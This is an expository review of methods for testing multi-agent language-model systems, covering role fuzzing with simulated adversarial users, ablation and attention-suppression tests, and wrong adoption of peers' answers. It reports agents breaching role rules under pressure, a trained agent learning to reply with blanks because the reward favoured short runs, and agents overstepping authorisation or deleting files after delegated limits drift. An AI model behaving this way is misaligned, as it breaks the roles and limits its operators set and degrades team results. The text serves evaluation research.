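Ordinary runs may never give an agent a reason to break a particular rule, so a low violation count can mean either that the agent kept the rule under pressure or that the rule was never tested. Fuzzing, a software testing method, runs a program on many generated inputs to find the ones that break it. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to roles, with simulated users as the inputs.

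They tested five roles: a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a villain in a game and a web agent that handles customer records. Each has four principles, such as the tutor's duty never to give the complete solution. A grid combines the principles with four things a user may want and four ways of pursuing them, which makes $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ cells. The test then proceeds as follows:

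1. A planner picks a cell that needs more testing and invents a user whose goal conflicts with the principle, such as a student with a quiz in a few minutes.
2. A second model plays this user for up to eight turns. It sees only the replies, never the judge's scores, so it can't tune its messages to the judge.
3. A monitor rejects messages that a real user in that situation would be unlikely to write.
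4. A judge scores every reply against all four principles as full adherence, partial deviation or clear breach.
5. The planner uses the scores to choose the next cells, and also creates variations of users who caused a breach.

With 240 conversations for each role and model, this method covered at least 89% of the grid. When Ghate and colleagues simply asked a model to invent difficult users, coverage was between 39% and 69%.

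The results depend heavily on whether partial deviations count.

| Role and principle | Model | Any violation | Clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor, no complete solutions | Qwen3 32B | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| Interviewer, remain an assessor | Qwen3 32B | 97.1% | 44.5% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 71.5% | 9.4% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.0% | 5.5% |
| Villain, stay in character | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 73.0% |

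As an interviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5 violated the assessor principle in 73.0% of conversations but clearly breached it in only 5.5%. The choice of which violations to count can also change the ranking, since Gemma does slightly better than Haiku if every violation counts but worse if only clear breaches do.

The looser measure, any deviation, is also less reliable. When rating the interviewer, the judge and the human labellers agreed on 60.5% of ratings for any deviation and 89.8% for a clear breach. Part of that gap may arise because clear breaches are rare, and high agreement is easier when both sides mostly answer no. Still, the headline rate of 73% rests on uncertain labels, so it should be reported with the clear-breach figure.

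In the validation, the judge marked a clear breach in 13 cases where two labellers agreed there was none. In 10 of these, the agent had breached the same principle earlier in the conversation, and the judge attributed that breach to a later reply. This error inflates the number of breaches counted by turn, but not the number of conversations with a breach.

These percentages are useful for finding weak rules and comparing models under the same pressure. They do not estimate how often an agent fails in normal use, because the method searches for failures and reuses whatever caused them. The tests also cover only user-facing agents, not agents that take over one another's jobs. A team could adapt the method to that case by simulating a colleague, such as a hurried coder who asks the reviewer to paste in the corrected line.

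### Why agents leave their roles

Maliha and colleagues hypothesise that an agent has more and more of other roles to imitate as the shared conversation grows. Its role prompt stays the same length, while the conversation fills with other agents planning, coding and approving. A 500-token role prompt makes up half of a 1,000-token context but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with different interests. They found that agents sometimes dropped their own role and mirrored their partner. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and appeared as conversations grew to seven or more agent turns.

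Context growth doesn't explain other results well. In *RoleFUZZER*, Qwen's tutor had clearly breached the targeted principle in 22% of conversations by its first reply and in 48% by its seventh, so almost half of the failures came before there was much conversation. In ChatDev, most overstepping takes place between the two executives during the opening phase, when they analyse the requirements. Context growth is very unlikely to be the main cause there, and the executives' broad, overlapping job descriptions seem a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues ran a version of *TeamBench* that blocked the tools but let the agents share their history. This could have helped to isolate the effect of shared context, but the result was inconclusive.

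Small model size may also contribute to role violations. Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 35.8% of ChatDev tasks with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and in 55.9% with a 2.5-billion one. Size clearly isn't the only factor, though. Advanced reasoning models in *Echoing* still mirrored their partners in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. As an interviewer, Qwen3 32B clearly breached the rule on structured assessment in 81.1% of conversations, while Gemma 4 31B, which is almost the same size, did so in 11.1%. Similarly, OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authorisation.

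Ghate and colleagues suspect that a model's training matters more, in particular whether the role conflicts with what the model has learned to do by default. Most breaches in their tests occurred where the role required the model to withhold help that the user wanted. When playing the villain, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character, whereas the two open models made the opposite mistake and kept playing after the user gave the agreed signal to stop. If this explanation is right, the reviewer will break the clause that forbids it to supply replacement code more often than the one that tells it to run the program, because only the first requires it to withhold something useful.

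Sometimes the limit changes before the agent acts on it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how "do not delete outside auth" can turn into "clean up irrelevant files" when an agent's memory stores it imprecisely. Permission to inspect a configuration can likewise become permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another. An agent that acts on the altered wording may be faithfully following the instructions it received.

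A trace can help distinguish these explanations. If growing context causes the violations, the share of turns with a violation should rise with the turn number. A cumulative count can't show this, because it never falls. If a trained default causes them, they should cluster on the same few clauses from the first turn onwards. If the limit changed before it reached the offending agent, its wording in that agent's prompt will differ from the original, and a reader can compare the two before attributing the violation to the model.

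## Testing whether an agent used what it was given

An agent can praise a colleague's plan and then use none of it. A coder can also follow the plan without mentioning it, for example by reading dates as day-first because the plan specified that format. Even when a program matches the plan, the coder might have made the same choice without it. A trace often doesn't show which of these happened. An ablation test can distinguish them by running the agent again with the message containing the plan removed or replaced and comparing the outputs.

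The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for the experiment. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of a model. For each agent that had changed its answer, they then forced an answer right after it read the other agents' responses, before it had written any reasoning. With Qwen3.5 9B, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. So an agent often writes its reasoning about a message after the message has already affected its answer.

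### Freezing the context and changing the message

The test needs a set of turns in which a relevant message was in the receiver's prompt.

1. Save everything else the receiver had at that turn: the rest of the prompt, the files, the tool results, the model version and its settings.
2. Rerun the turn with the real message several times, to see how much the output varies when nothing changes.
3. Rerun it with no message, but give the receiver the same number of turns.
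4. Rerun it with a message that the same sender wrote for another task, of about the same length and in the same format.
5. Rerun it with a message that the receiver's own model wrote, using the sender's instructions and the same token limit.
6. Score all the outputs in the same way and compare them task by task.

Step 3 keeps the number of turns constant because an extra turn alone sometimes leads agents to change their answer. In step 5, the message should still carry the sender's name. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's response as the receiver's own earlier one, without changing a word, its influence rose by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, depending on the model. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

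The reliability of a rerun depends on the saved state. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, distinguish three cases. If the trace records everything that affects what happens next, and the rerun restores it, the comparison is exact apart from sampling noise. If some component is random, the rerun can sample it again, which adds noise but no bias. If something is neither recorded nor resampled, such as a website that has changed since the first run, there is no guarantee that the comparison is unbiased. For the household-expenses program, this means restoring the coder's folder as well as its prompt, because otherwise the second run could start with a half-written program left over from the first.

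The tester also has to decide whether to stop the run after the receiver's output, which tests whether the receiver used the message, or continue to the end, which tests whether the message affected the final outcome. The two tests can give different results because deleting a message from the shared record also changes what later agents read. For example, if neither the coder nor the reviewer sees the plan, either one's lack of it could explain a worse final program. Changing only the coder's prompt avoids this ambiguity when testing the coder.

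Continuing to the end is also noisy. Chen and colleagues compare $n$ alternative messages at one point in a run and continue each of them $c$ times. The noise in one message's estimated value has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final score for a given message. If a run succeeds half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. With four messages and four continuations each, the standard deviation is then about 29 percentage points, and getting it down to 5 points would take about 133 continuations per message. It is usually better to test many turns a few times each than to seek a verdict on one.

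### What the comparisons measure

Zhang and Emu (2027) used these four kinds of message (real, none, another task's and self-written) to audit a latent channel, in which agents pass on their models' internal values instead of text. Nobody can read these messages, so only an experiment can show whether the receiver uses them. The audit, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (released in July 2026 for a 2027 conference), has five measures.

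| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, such as whether its answer was right | Whether the message contains the information at all |
| Positive listening | Receiver's predictions with the real message and with none | Whether having a message changes anything |
| Causal influence of communication | Receiver's predictions with the real message and with another task's | Whether it matters which message arrives |
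| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and with another task's | Whether content about this task improves the result |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and with a self-written one | Whether a separate agent adds anything |

If $U$ is the accuracy with each message, the overall effect of the message splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

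The first part is the effect of receiving a message from the wrong task, and the second is the content-attributable gain. Zhang and Emu measured both, in percentage points, on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics) with two sizes of Qwen3.

| Problems and model | Overall effect | Effect of another task's message | Content gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
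| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, the content of the message mattered. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6 points, and the right content recovered 5 of them. Because the net change was so small, someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the receiver had ignored the message. In the last row, most of the 10-point gain remained when the message was about a different problem, so someone who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how much the content mattered.

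The self-substitution gap can overstate the evidence that a second agent helps, so it should also be read alongside the other comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the gap was 10 points, but so was the overall effect, which means the self-written message did no better than no message. A message about the wrong problem added 8 points. This pattern is hard to explain if the second agent's help was what mattered. The test used only 40 problems, so 10 points is a net difference of four problems, and chance may explain part of it.

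The audit's main weakness is its small samples, which matter most when trying to show that an agent ignored its input. A non-significant result doesn't show this. Zhang and Emu counted an effect as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lay within one point of zero, and none of the intervals for content gain or the self-substitution gap on these problems did. If swapping the message changed the outcome in 10% of tasks, with gains and losses that cancelled exactly, it would take about 150 tasks to show that the effect is within 5 points of zero, and about 3,800 to show that it is within 1 point.

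Most of the audit carries over to text. A tester who controls the prompt can send all four kinds of message, and the accuracy comparisons work unchanged. Positive signalling is easier to check, since a person can read the message and see whether it contains the fact. The two measures based on predictions need the model's token probabilities, but a tester without them can instead count how often the outputs differ.

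Choosing the wrong-task message is harder with text, because an agent may notice that the plan is for another file, ignore it, and act much as if it had no message. It therefore helps to add a version of the real message with only the relevant fact removed. Zhang and Emu's check of their own software is also worth copying. They ran the real message through the code that swaps messages and required a difference of zero, which would expose a script that accidentally deletes part of the prompt.

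### An irrelevant message also changes answers

The easiest mistake is to skip the wrong-task message. Without that comparison, an answer that changes when the real message is removed doesn't show that the agent used it. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how unreliable that inference is for text. A helper agent wrote background knowledge for a multiple-choice question, and a receiver read it and answered. Giving the receiver the background for a different question changed between 4% and 30% of its answers compared with giving it no message.

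The receiver always chose the most probable next token, and an unchanged rerun reproduced every answer, so random variation doesn't explain the changes. The next table compares the two messages for three pairs of Qwen models. The models in the largest pair have 7 and 8 billion parameters. "Net gain" is the number of answers the message changed from wrong to right minus the number it changed from right to wrong.

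| Models and benchmark | Questions | Answers changed: real message | Answers changed: another question's | Net gain: real message | Net gain: another question's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenBookQA | 742 | 45.7% | 28.7% | 61 | 31 |
| Small, ARC | 299 | 48.5% | 29.8% | 16 | 20 |
| Medium, OpenBookQA | 742 | 23.5% | 20.5% | 33 | 17 |
| Medium, ARC | 299 | 17.4% | 12.0% | 4 | 3 |
| Large, OpenBookQA | 742 | 9.7% | 9.2% | 28 | 7 |
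| Large, ARC | 299 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6 | 3 |
| Large, MMLU-Pro | 2,641 | 21.2% | 20.3% | 37 | 24 |

For the large models on OpenBookQA, the real message changed 72 answers and the irrelevant one changed 68, so the share of changed answers is almost useless for telling whether the receiver used the content. The direction of the changes is more informative. The real message gained 28 questions and the irrelevant one gained 7, a content gain of 21 questions, or 2.8 percentage points.

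Surprisingly, the irrelevant message raised accuracy in all seven rows. This may be partly because the receiver's prompt was worded differently when it contained a message, or because background for one science question sometimes helps with another. Comparing the real message only with no message would therefore have overstated how much its content helped.

Small models are sensitive to other harmless changes too. Moving each answer option down one place changed between 7% and 75% of answers. Stronger models may be less sensitive, so each team needs to measure how often harmless changes alter its own agents' output.

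A low rate of changed answers doesn't prove that the receiver ignored the message either. In another test, Li and colleagues gave the large helper, but not the receiver, the science fact behind each OpenBookQA question. The net gain rose from 28 to 53 questions, but the share of changed answers stayed at about 10%. On the other 90%, the receiver gave the same answer with or without the message, so those answers can't show whether it read the fact. Tasks that the receiver fails on its own are far more useful for this test.

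### Two coders with the same score

Suppose a team wants to know whether its coder uses the planner's plans. It tests two models as the coder on 100 expense files, each with its own quirks, such as a date order or an unusual decimal mark. The numbers, which are invented, show how many of the 100 programs work.

| Plan in the coder's prompt | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| A plan for another file | 71 | 61 |
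| A plan written by the coder's own model | 72 | 64 |
| The planner's plan | 72 | 72 |

Both coders gain 12 programs from the planner's plan, so comparing runs with and without the planner gives the same result for both. Coder A gains 11 of its 12 from receiving any plan at all, perhaps because numbered steps prompt it to work more carefully, and only 1 from the plan's content. For coder B, the content accounts for 11 and receiving any plan for 1. Coder B's own model could have supplied 3 of those 11, so the planner contributed the other 8.

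With 100 files, these figures are still rough. If 15 of coder B's programs worked only with the right plan and 4 worked only with a plan for another file, the 95% interval for coder B's content gain runs from about 3 to 19 points. If those counts were 9 and 8 for coder A, the interval runs from about −7 to 9 points. Coder B almost certainly uses the plans. Coder A may ignore them, but the test hasn't ruled out a useful gain.

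A plan for another file can also contain false information about this one. If it gives the wrong date order and the coder obeys, the program fails because the coder used its input. This lowers the wrong-plan score and makes the content gain look larger. That is why the comparison with no plan has to stay in the table, along with a plan from which someone has removed only the line about dates. (Whether an agent should have trusted a wrong message is a separate question.)

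### Planting a fact the agent can't work out

One way to test whether a coder started over in a particular run is to give it a fact it can't derive and look for that fact in the program. This is more direct than using average scores, which don't show what happened in a single run.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built team tasks around facts like this. In one, the team has to calculate payroll tax, and only one participant knows that George received $5,012. They chose each set of facts to support the right decision only when none was missing. They also checked that no participant could reach the decision alone. Language models did much of this checking, so a tester who borrows the method should try to solve a few tasks with one fact removed.

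In the household-expenses program, the plan could state that the bank marks refunds with the code 4817 and that the program must subtract them. The coder can't see the sample file, so it can learn the code only from the plan. If its program subtracts the rows marked 4817, the coder used that line of the plan, and if the program adds every row, the coder didn't. The test file must contain refunds with that code so that the planted fact is true.

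The date order would be a poor test, because a coder that ignores the plan still has about a 50% chance of getting it right. Such a coder would pass five independent runs in a row about 3% of the time. It would guess a random four-digit code once in 10,000 runs. If the code changes between runs, the coder also can't have found it in a file left over from an earlier run.

The presence of the code proves only that the coder used one line, so it helps to plant several facts, near the beginning, middle and end of the plan. The result also has to be read together with what else the coder did:

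- If the code is present and the coder drew up its own plan as well, it repeated work but didn't re-solve the task from scratch.
- If the code is missing and the coder planned everything again, this is strong evidence of re-solving from scratch, provided the plan was in its prompt and it gave no reason for rejecting it.
- If the code is missing but the program follows the rest of the plan, the coder overlooked a detail.

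### Hiding messages from the agent that decides

Planted facts can also be lost before they reach the agent that needs them. Across eight models, Park and colleagues found that success fell by 22.9 percentage points when they divided the facts among a team instead of giving them all to one model. It fell by another 19.9 points when participants had to find the facts in documents. Neither figure measures how often agents ignored what they were given. In some of the finance tasks, nearly all the participants with necessary facts spoke, but the coordinator's questions were so narrow that they passed on only part of what they had.

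To isolate the final decision, Park and colleagues kept all the participants' messages fixed and reran only that step, with some messages hidden. They did this on 44 tax problems in which one participant held all but one of the necessary facts and some participants held none. When the participants without facts had also received source documents, the group as a whole succeeded in 21.2% of runs. Hiding those participants' messages raised this to 68.9%. When they had received no documents, hiding their messages made almost no difference (69.9% with the messages visible, 68.9% with them hidden).

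The participants who held the necessary facts sent the same messages in both versions. A labeller reading the failed runs would see relevant input in the prompt and a decision that didn't reflect it, and would probably mark many of the runs as input neglect. That label might be right, but it would hide that other participants' messages caused the failures. Park and colleagues can't tell whether those messages did harm through their length or their content. Replacing the messages with neutral text of the same length would help to separate the two effects.

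A related test added sentences that correctly combined facts already in the transcript. With Qwen3 32B as both the participants and the decision maker, success rose by 14.6 points. When GPT-5.5 made the decision from Qwen3 32B's messages, success rose by only 5.7 points. So an agent that seems to ignore two facts may have read both but failed to combine them, and a stronger model needs less help with this.

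Rerunning only the last decision is cheap, but it can't detect neglect between the earlier agents, whose messages stay fixed.

### Suppressing attention to a message

Deleting a message changes the length and layout of the prompt. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead leave the message in place and stop the model from using it. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much information it takes from each earlier token. Software can set this amount to zero for every token in the message.

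In November 2025, the lazy-agent study used this method to see whether two agents were really collaborating. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, examined ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and a "reasoning" agent carries it out. They suppressed attention to one agent's turn and measured how far the probabilities for the next turn shifted. A small shift means that the turn had little influence. They compared three versions on MATH500:

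| Agents | Accuracy | The reasoning agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% | Substantial |
| Trained together | 74.4% | Much weaker than the meta-thinking agent's |
| Trained together, with a prompt that forbids trivial replies | 75.6% | Stronger, but still below the untrained version |

During joint training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. In one transcript, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520, twice the right answer. The reasoning agent replied with a blank, and the wrong answer became the final one.

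The accuracy figures are weak evidence that this did harm, since a difference of 0.6 points on 500 problems is only three problems. Across seven benchmarks, the trained pair did better than the untrained one, averaging 52.0% against 50.2%. But a single agent trained on its own averaged 55.1%, so the second agent apparently didn't justify the extra complexity.

Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. Other things being equal, each turn in a successful two-turn run gets twice the reinforcement of a turn in a successful four-turn run, and a blank reply is a quick way to finish. They found that runs with lazy behaviour were shorter early in training. The same division should also penalise short failed runs more, although they argue the opposite, so the bias towards short runs probably depends on how often those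 runs succeed. When they removed the division and rewarded influential turns, among other changes, both agents' influence grew and the average rose to 58.4%.

Low influence doesn't show which agent is at fault, so a tester has to read the message before interpreting the number. The meta-thinking agent can't use a blank reply, so in that case the sender failed. If the reply had contained a correction and still had no influence, the receiver would have neglected it.

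Batra and colleagues used a stricter version of the test in October 2026. They took agents whose colleagues disagreed with them and measured the margin $m$, the log of the probability of the colleagues' answer divided by that of the agent's own. They then blocked attention to the colleagues' messages in every layer where this was possible, and calculated the share of influence removed:

$$\frac{m_{\text{message}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{message}} - m_{\text{filler}}}.$$

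"Filler" is neutral text of equal length that replaces the messages. If $m$ is 1 with the messages, −1 with filler and −0.6 with the block, the block removed 80% of the messages' influence.

That was also the real figure for Qwen3.5 9B. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 132%, and for Gemma 4 E4B it was 117%. A figure above 100% means the block moved the agent further from its colleagues' answer than filler did, so the two ways of removing a message aren't equivalent. As a control, Batra et al. instead blocked an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response. This increased the colleagues' influence in Qwen and Gemma, so the reduction wasn't just a side effect of blocking text.

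Qwen's remaining 20% points to a limitation of the method. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the others carry information forward in a running state that the block doesn't affect. In a model like this, an attention test can miss part of a message's influence and overstate how much the agent ignores.

The same study also tested which part of a message matters by editing the text. The test needs only the probabilities of the answer options. In Qwen, a colleague's answer alone shifted the margin by 0.59 logits, and the reasoning without the answer shifted it by 1.31. In Llama, the sum of these separate effects was 0.69 logits less than the effect of the whole message, so removing one part at a time can underestimate how much an agent used.

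### What each test costs

| Test | Access needed | Typical cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of message | Control of the prompt | Seven receiver runs per task in Zhang and Emu's design, which uses four wrong-task messages | Needs many tasks |
| Planted fact | Control of the prompt and the task | One run, plus the work of inventing a fact | Covers only the planted lines |
| Hiding messages at the final decision | Saved messages | One rerun of the decision per version | Misses neglect between earlier agents |
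| Continuing to the end | A state that the system can restore | 16 continuations for one turn, with four messages and four continuations each | Noisy for a single turn |
| Removing the answer or the reasoning | Token probabilities | One short calculation per version | Works best with fixed answer options |
| Suppressing attention | The model's weights and internals | One extra calculation per turn | Can miss influence in models with other kinds of layer |

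Repeating measurements multiplies the number of runs. Zhang and Emu tested the 4B model on 100 GSM8K problems with three random seeds each, which took 2,100 receiver runs. Attention suppression takes much less compute per turn because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

The planted fact is the best first test for most teams. If the planted code appears in every program, the coder is at least reading the plan, and the larger test can wait until the team has another reason to doubt that the planner helps. If the code is often missing, the team can check the saved prompts to see whether the plan arrived, then use the four kinds of message to find out how much of the planner's work the coder is using.

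## Telling neglect from justified disregard

A coder agent that uses little of the planner's work may be right to do so. Plans contain mistakes, and an agent that ignores a wrong message has done well. Counting every ignored message as a failure penalises good judgement, and trying to fix these supposed failures can make the results worse.

### Four cases and two rates

A message can be right or wrong, and the receiver can follow it or ignore it.

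| | Receiver follows it | Receiver ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Message right | Good use of input | Missed help |
| Message wrong | Wrong adoption | Justified disregard |

Research on how people use AI advice divides decisions in much the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds a restriction: if the person had already reached the same answer as the AI, the outcome doesn't show whether they relied on it. The same goes for agents, so a tester also needs to know what the receiver answers without the message. Two rates follow:

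$$H = P(\text{final answer wrong} \mid \text{message right, agent alone wrong})$$

$$W = P(\text{final answer copies the message} \mid \text{message wrong, agent alone right})$$

$H$ is the missed-help rate and $W$ the wrong-adoption rate.

Suppose the coder can now open the sample file and work out the date order itself, and the plan also states a date order. A team runs the coder on 400 files, with and without the plan's line about dates. The team then tries a new prompt that tells the coder to treat every line of the plan as final. The counts are invented.

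| Plan's date order | Coder without that line | Files | Wrong programs, original prompt | Wrong programs, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 9 | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 400 | 73 | 84 |

With the original prompt, $H$ is 24/80 = 30% and $W$ is 9/60 = 15%. The new prompt cuts $H$ to 10% but raises $W$ to 60%, and the coder writes 84 wrong programs instead of 73. A team that measured only neglect would mistake the new prompt for an improvement.

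The new prompt fixes 16 files and breaks 27. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the planner is wrong where the coder would have been right. That was the case for 60 files here. If it had been 20, the same change in $W$ would have broken only 9 files, and the prompt would have helped overall.

Both rates are necessary because a useless agent can score perfectly on either one. A coder that never reads the plan has $W = 0$, and one that copies everything has $H = 0$.

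The rates describe results, so they don't replace the input-neglect label, which describes behaviour. With the original prompt, the coder departed from the plan's date order in 75 files and was right to do so in 51 of them. In some of those 51, the coder may have been right by luck, without having read the line. It's safer to call disregard justified only if the trace contains a reason, such as "row 12 has 04/13, so the month comes first". A coder that considers a correct plan and rejects it for a bad reason still adds to $H$, but that is disagreement with the planner rather than neglect.

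The tester also has to decide in advance which answer counts as right. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when a supplied document contradicts that answer. The documents are deliberately false, and the scoring treats the answers they support as correct. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model reads its context, but in a working team, keeping the original answer despite a false document would be justified disregard.

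### The same trade-off in real models

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured something close to both rates. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. Here $H$ comes from the runs in which all six peers were right, and $W$ from those in which all six gave the same wrong answer. ($W$ is slightly too high because it includes switches to any wrong answer.)

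| Model | Missed help ($H$) | Wrong adoption ($W$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen copies its peers' answers almost every time, while Gemma hardly ever changes its own. Neither model seems to evaluate the answers, though the peers gave no reasons, so there was little to evaluate.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimous wrong group added 47.3 percentage points to the share of right answers that models abandoned, while a unanimous right group added only 18.8 points to the share of wrong answers that they corrected. But the comparison is uneven because the mixed group already favoured the right answer, with three votes against one for each wrong option, so going to six right votes is a smaller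 change than going to six wrong ones. Questions that a model gets wrong on its own are also probably harder.

They also tested a common fix, asking the model to reconsider its answer at the end. When its peers all gave the same wrong answer, the model abandoned 41.2% of its right answers, down from 63.9%. When its peers all gave the right answer, it corrected 33.4% of its wrong answers, down from 52.7%. So the fix made models less likely to change their answers, whether their peers were right or wrong.

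A similar calculation applies to warnings. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a small critic model watch an agent and step in when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

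$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so the critic could help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. Qwen3 8B failed 89%, and in the full test the best version of the critic raised its success by 2.8 points. On a question-answering benchmark where MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time, the same critic cut its success to between 35% and 39%. The critic was good at predicting failure, but that didn't help an agent that couldn't cope with the interruption.

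A fix can also look better than it is when most messages are right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was correct in 75% of trials. More detailed advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often, not because they were better at telling good advice from bad.

### Correct answers that a message overrides

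In September 2026, Gong, Zhang and colleagues studied wrong adoption in a controlled experiment (*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*). An upstream agent drafts an answer, and a receiver reviews the draft and gives the final answer. The two-by-two design varies whether the receiver has its own evidence, such as the relevant passages, and whether it sees the upstream message or a neutral placeholder. The value of the message is the receiver's score with the message minus its score with the placeholder.

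These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, with gpt-4o-mini as both agents:

| Receiver's evidence | Message shown | Message hidden | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 33.1 | +34.3 |
| Relevant passages | 67.2 | 72.9 | −5.7 |

The message doubled the score when the receiver had no evidence, but lowered it when the receiver did. Among receivers that saw the message, scores were almost identical with and without evidence, so the evidence added almost nothing once the receiver had the message.

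The message was worth less when evidence was available, in all 25 combinations of five receivers and five benchmarks. This is expected, because evidence makes any message more redundant. In the more interesting cases, which Gong and colleagues call substitution, the receiver would have answered correctly without the upstream answer but switches to that same wrong answer after seeing it. They counted the receiver as able to answer a question alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without the message.

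Receivers could answer 2,667 questions correctly on their own, but got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when given the upstream agent's message. The error rate was highest, at 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases and found that the receiver had copied the upstream agent's mistake in 77 of them (94%).

The 11.1% and 32% understate the wrong-adoption rate, because they also count questions on which the upstream agent was right and there was no error to adopt. For gpt-4o-mini on BIRD, the published counts are detailed enough to work out both rates:

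- The upstream agent was right and the receiver alone was wrong on 17 questions. The receiver stayed wrong on 3, so $H$ is about 18%.
- The upstream agent was wrong and the receiver alone was right on another 17. The receiver ended up wrong on 11, so $W$ is about 65%.

The published override rate for this combination is 20.7%. With only 17 questions in each group, both estimates are rough, but the difference between them is large. The overall score would not show this difference. It rose by only 1.3 points because 14 answers went from wrong to right while 12 went from right to wrong.

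Several simpler explanations did not account for receivers abandoning correct answers. On HotpotQA, gpt-4o-mini abandoned 17 of 64 correct answers when the draft was labelled as coming from a "teammate", 16 when it was labelled as coming from an "unverified tool", and 18 when it had no label. Letting the receiver answer first didn't prevent this either. Another control used the same review step with and without the message. Across three receivers, on questions the upstream agent got wrong, 47 answers were right only without the message and 5 only with it, so the extra look at the question doesn't explain the losses.

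These failures are hard to find by reading. One question was which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. The evidence provided gave Wang's birthplace as Hong Kong and Richter's as Connecticut, and DeepSeek V3.2 picks Richter when it works alone. When it is given a teammate's draft that names Wang, it writes that the teammate "oddly picks" him, but then also answers Wang "for consistency". Two annotators read 60 reasoning traces like this from DeepSeek and Kimi and found that the model receiving the draft had cited the relevant evidence in nearly all of them, so a labeller checking for neglected input would see an agent that had discussed everything it was given.

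A wrong answer can also come with useful reasoning. When Kimi K2.6 was the upstream agent on another set of multi-step questions, its wrong messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could answer alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't, usually because the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning. Labelling individual claims as right or wrong is therefore better than labelling whole messages.

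### Why more information can hurt

In theory, an extra message should never lower a receiver's average score. Let $u(a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ is right and 0 otherwise, $e$ the receiver's evidence and $m$ the message. For an ideal decision-maker,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e, m]\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid e]\big].$$

After the message arrives, the receiver can still give whatever answer it would have given from the evidence alone. This is a standard result in value-of-information theory, and it assumes free disposal, meaning that the receiver can ignore the message without penalty.

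Gong and colleagues found that receivers that had evidence did significantly worse with the message than without it in 13 of 20 combinations (6 after a strict correction for multiple tests). They conclude that free disposal fails, meaning the receiver can't effectively ignore a wrong message.

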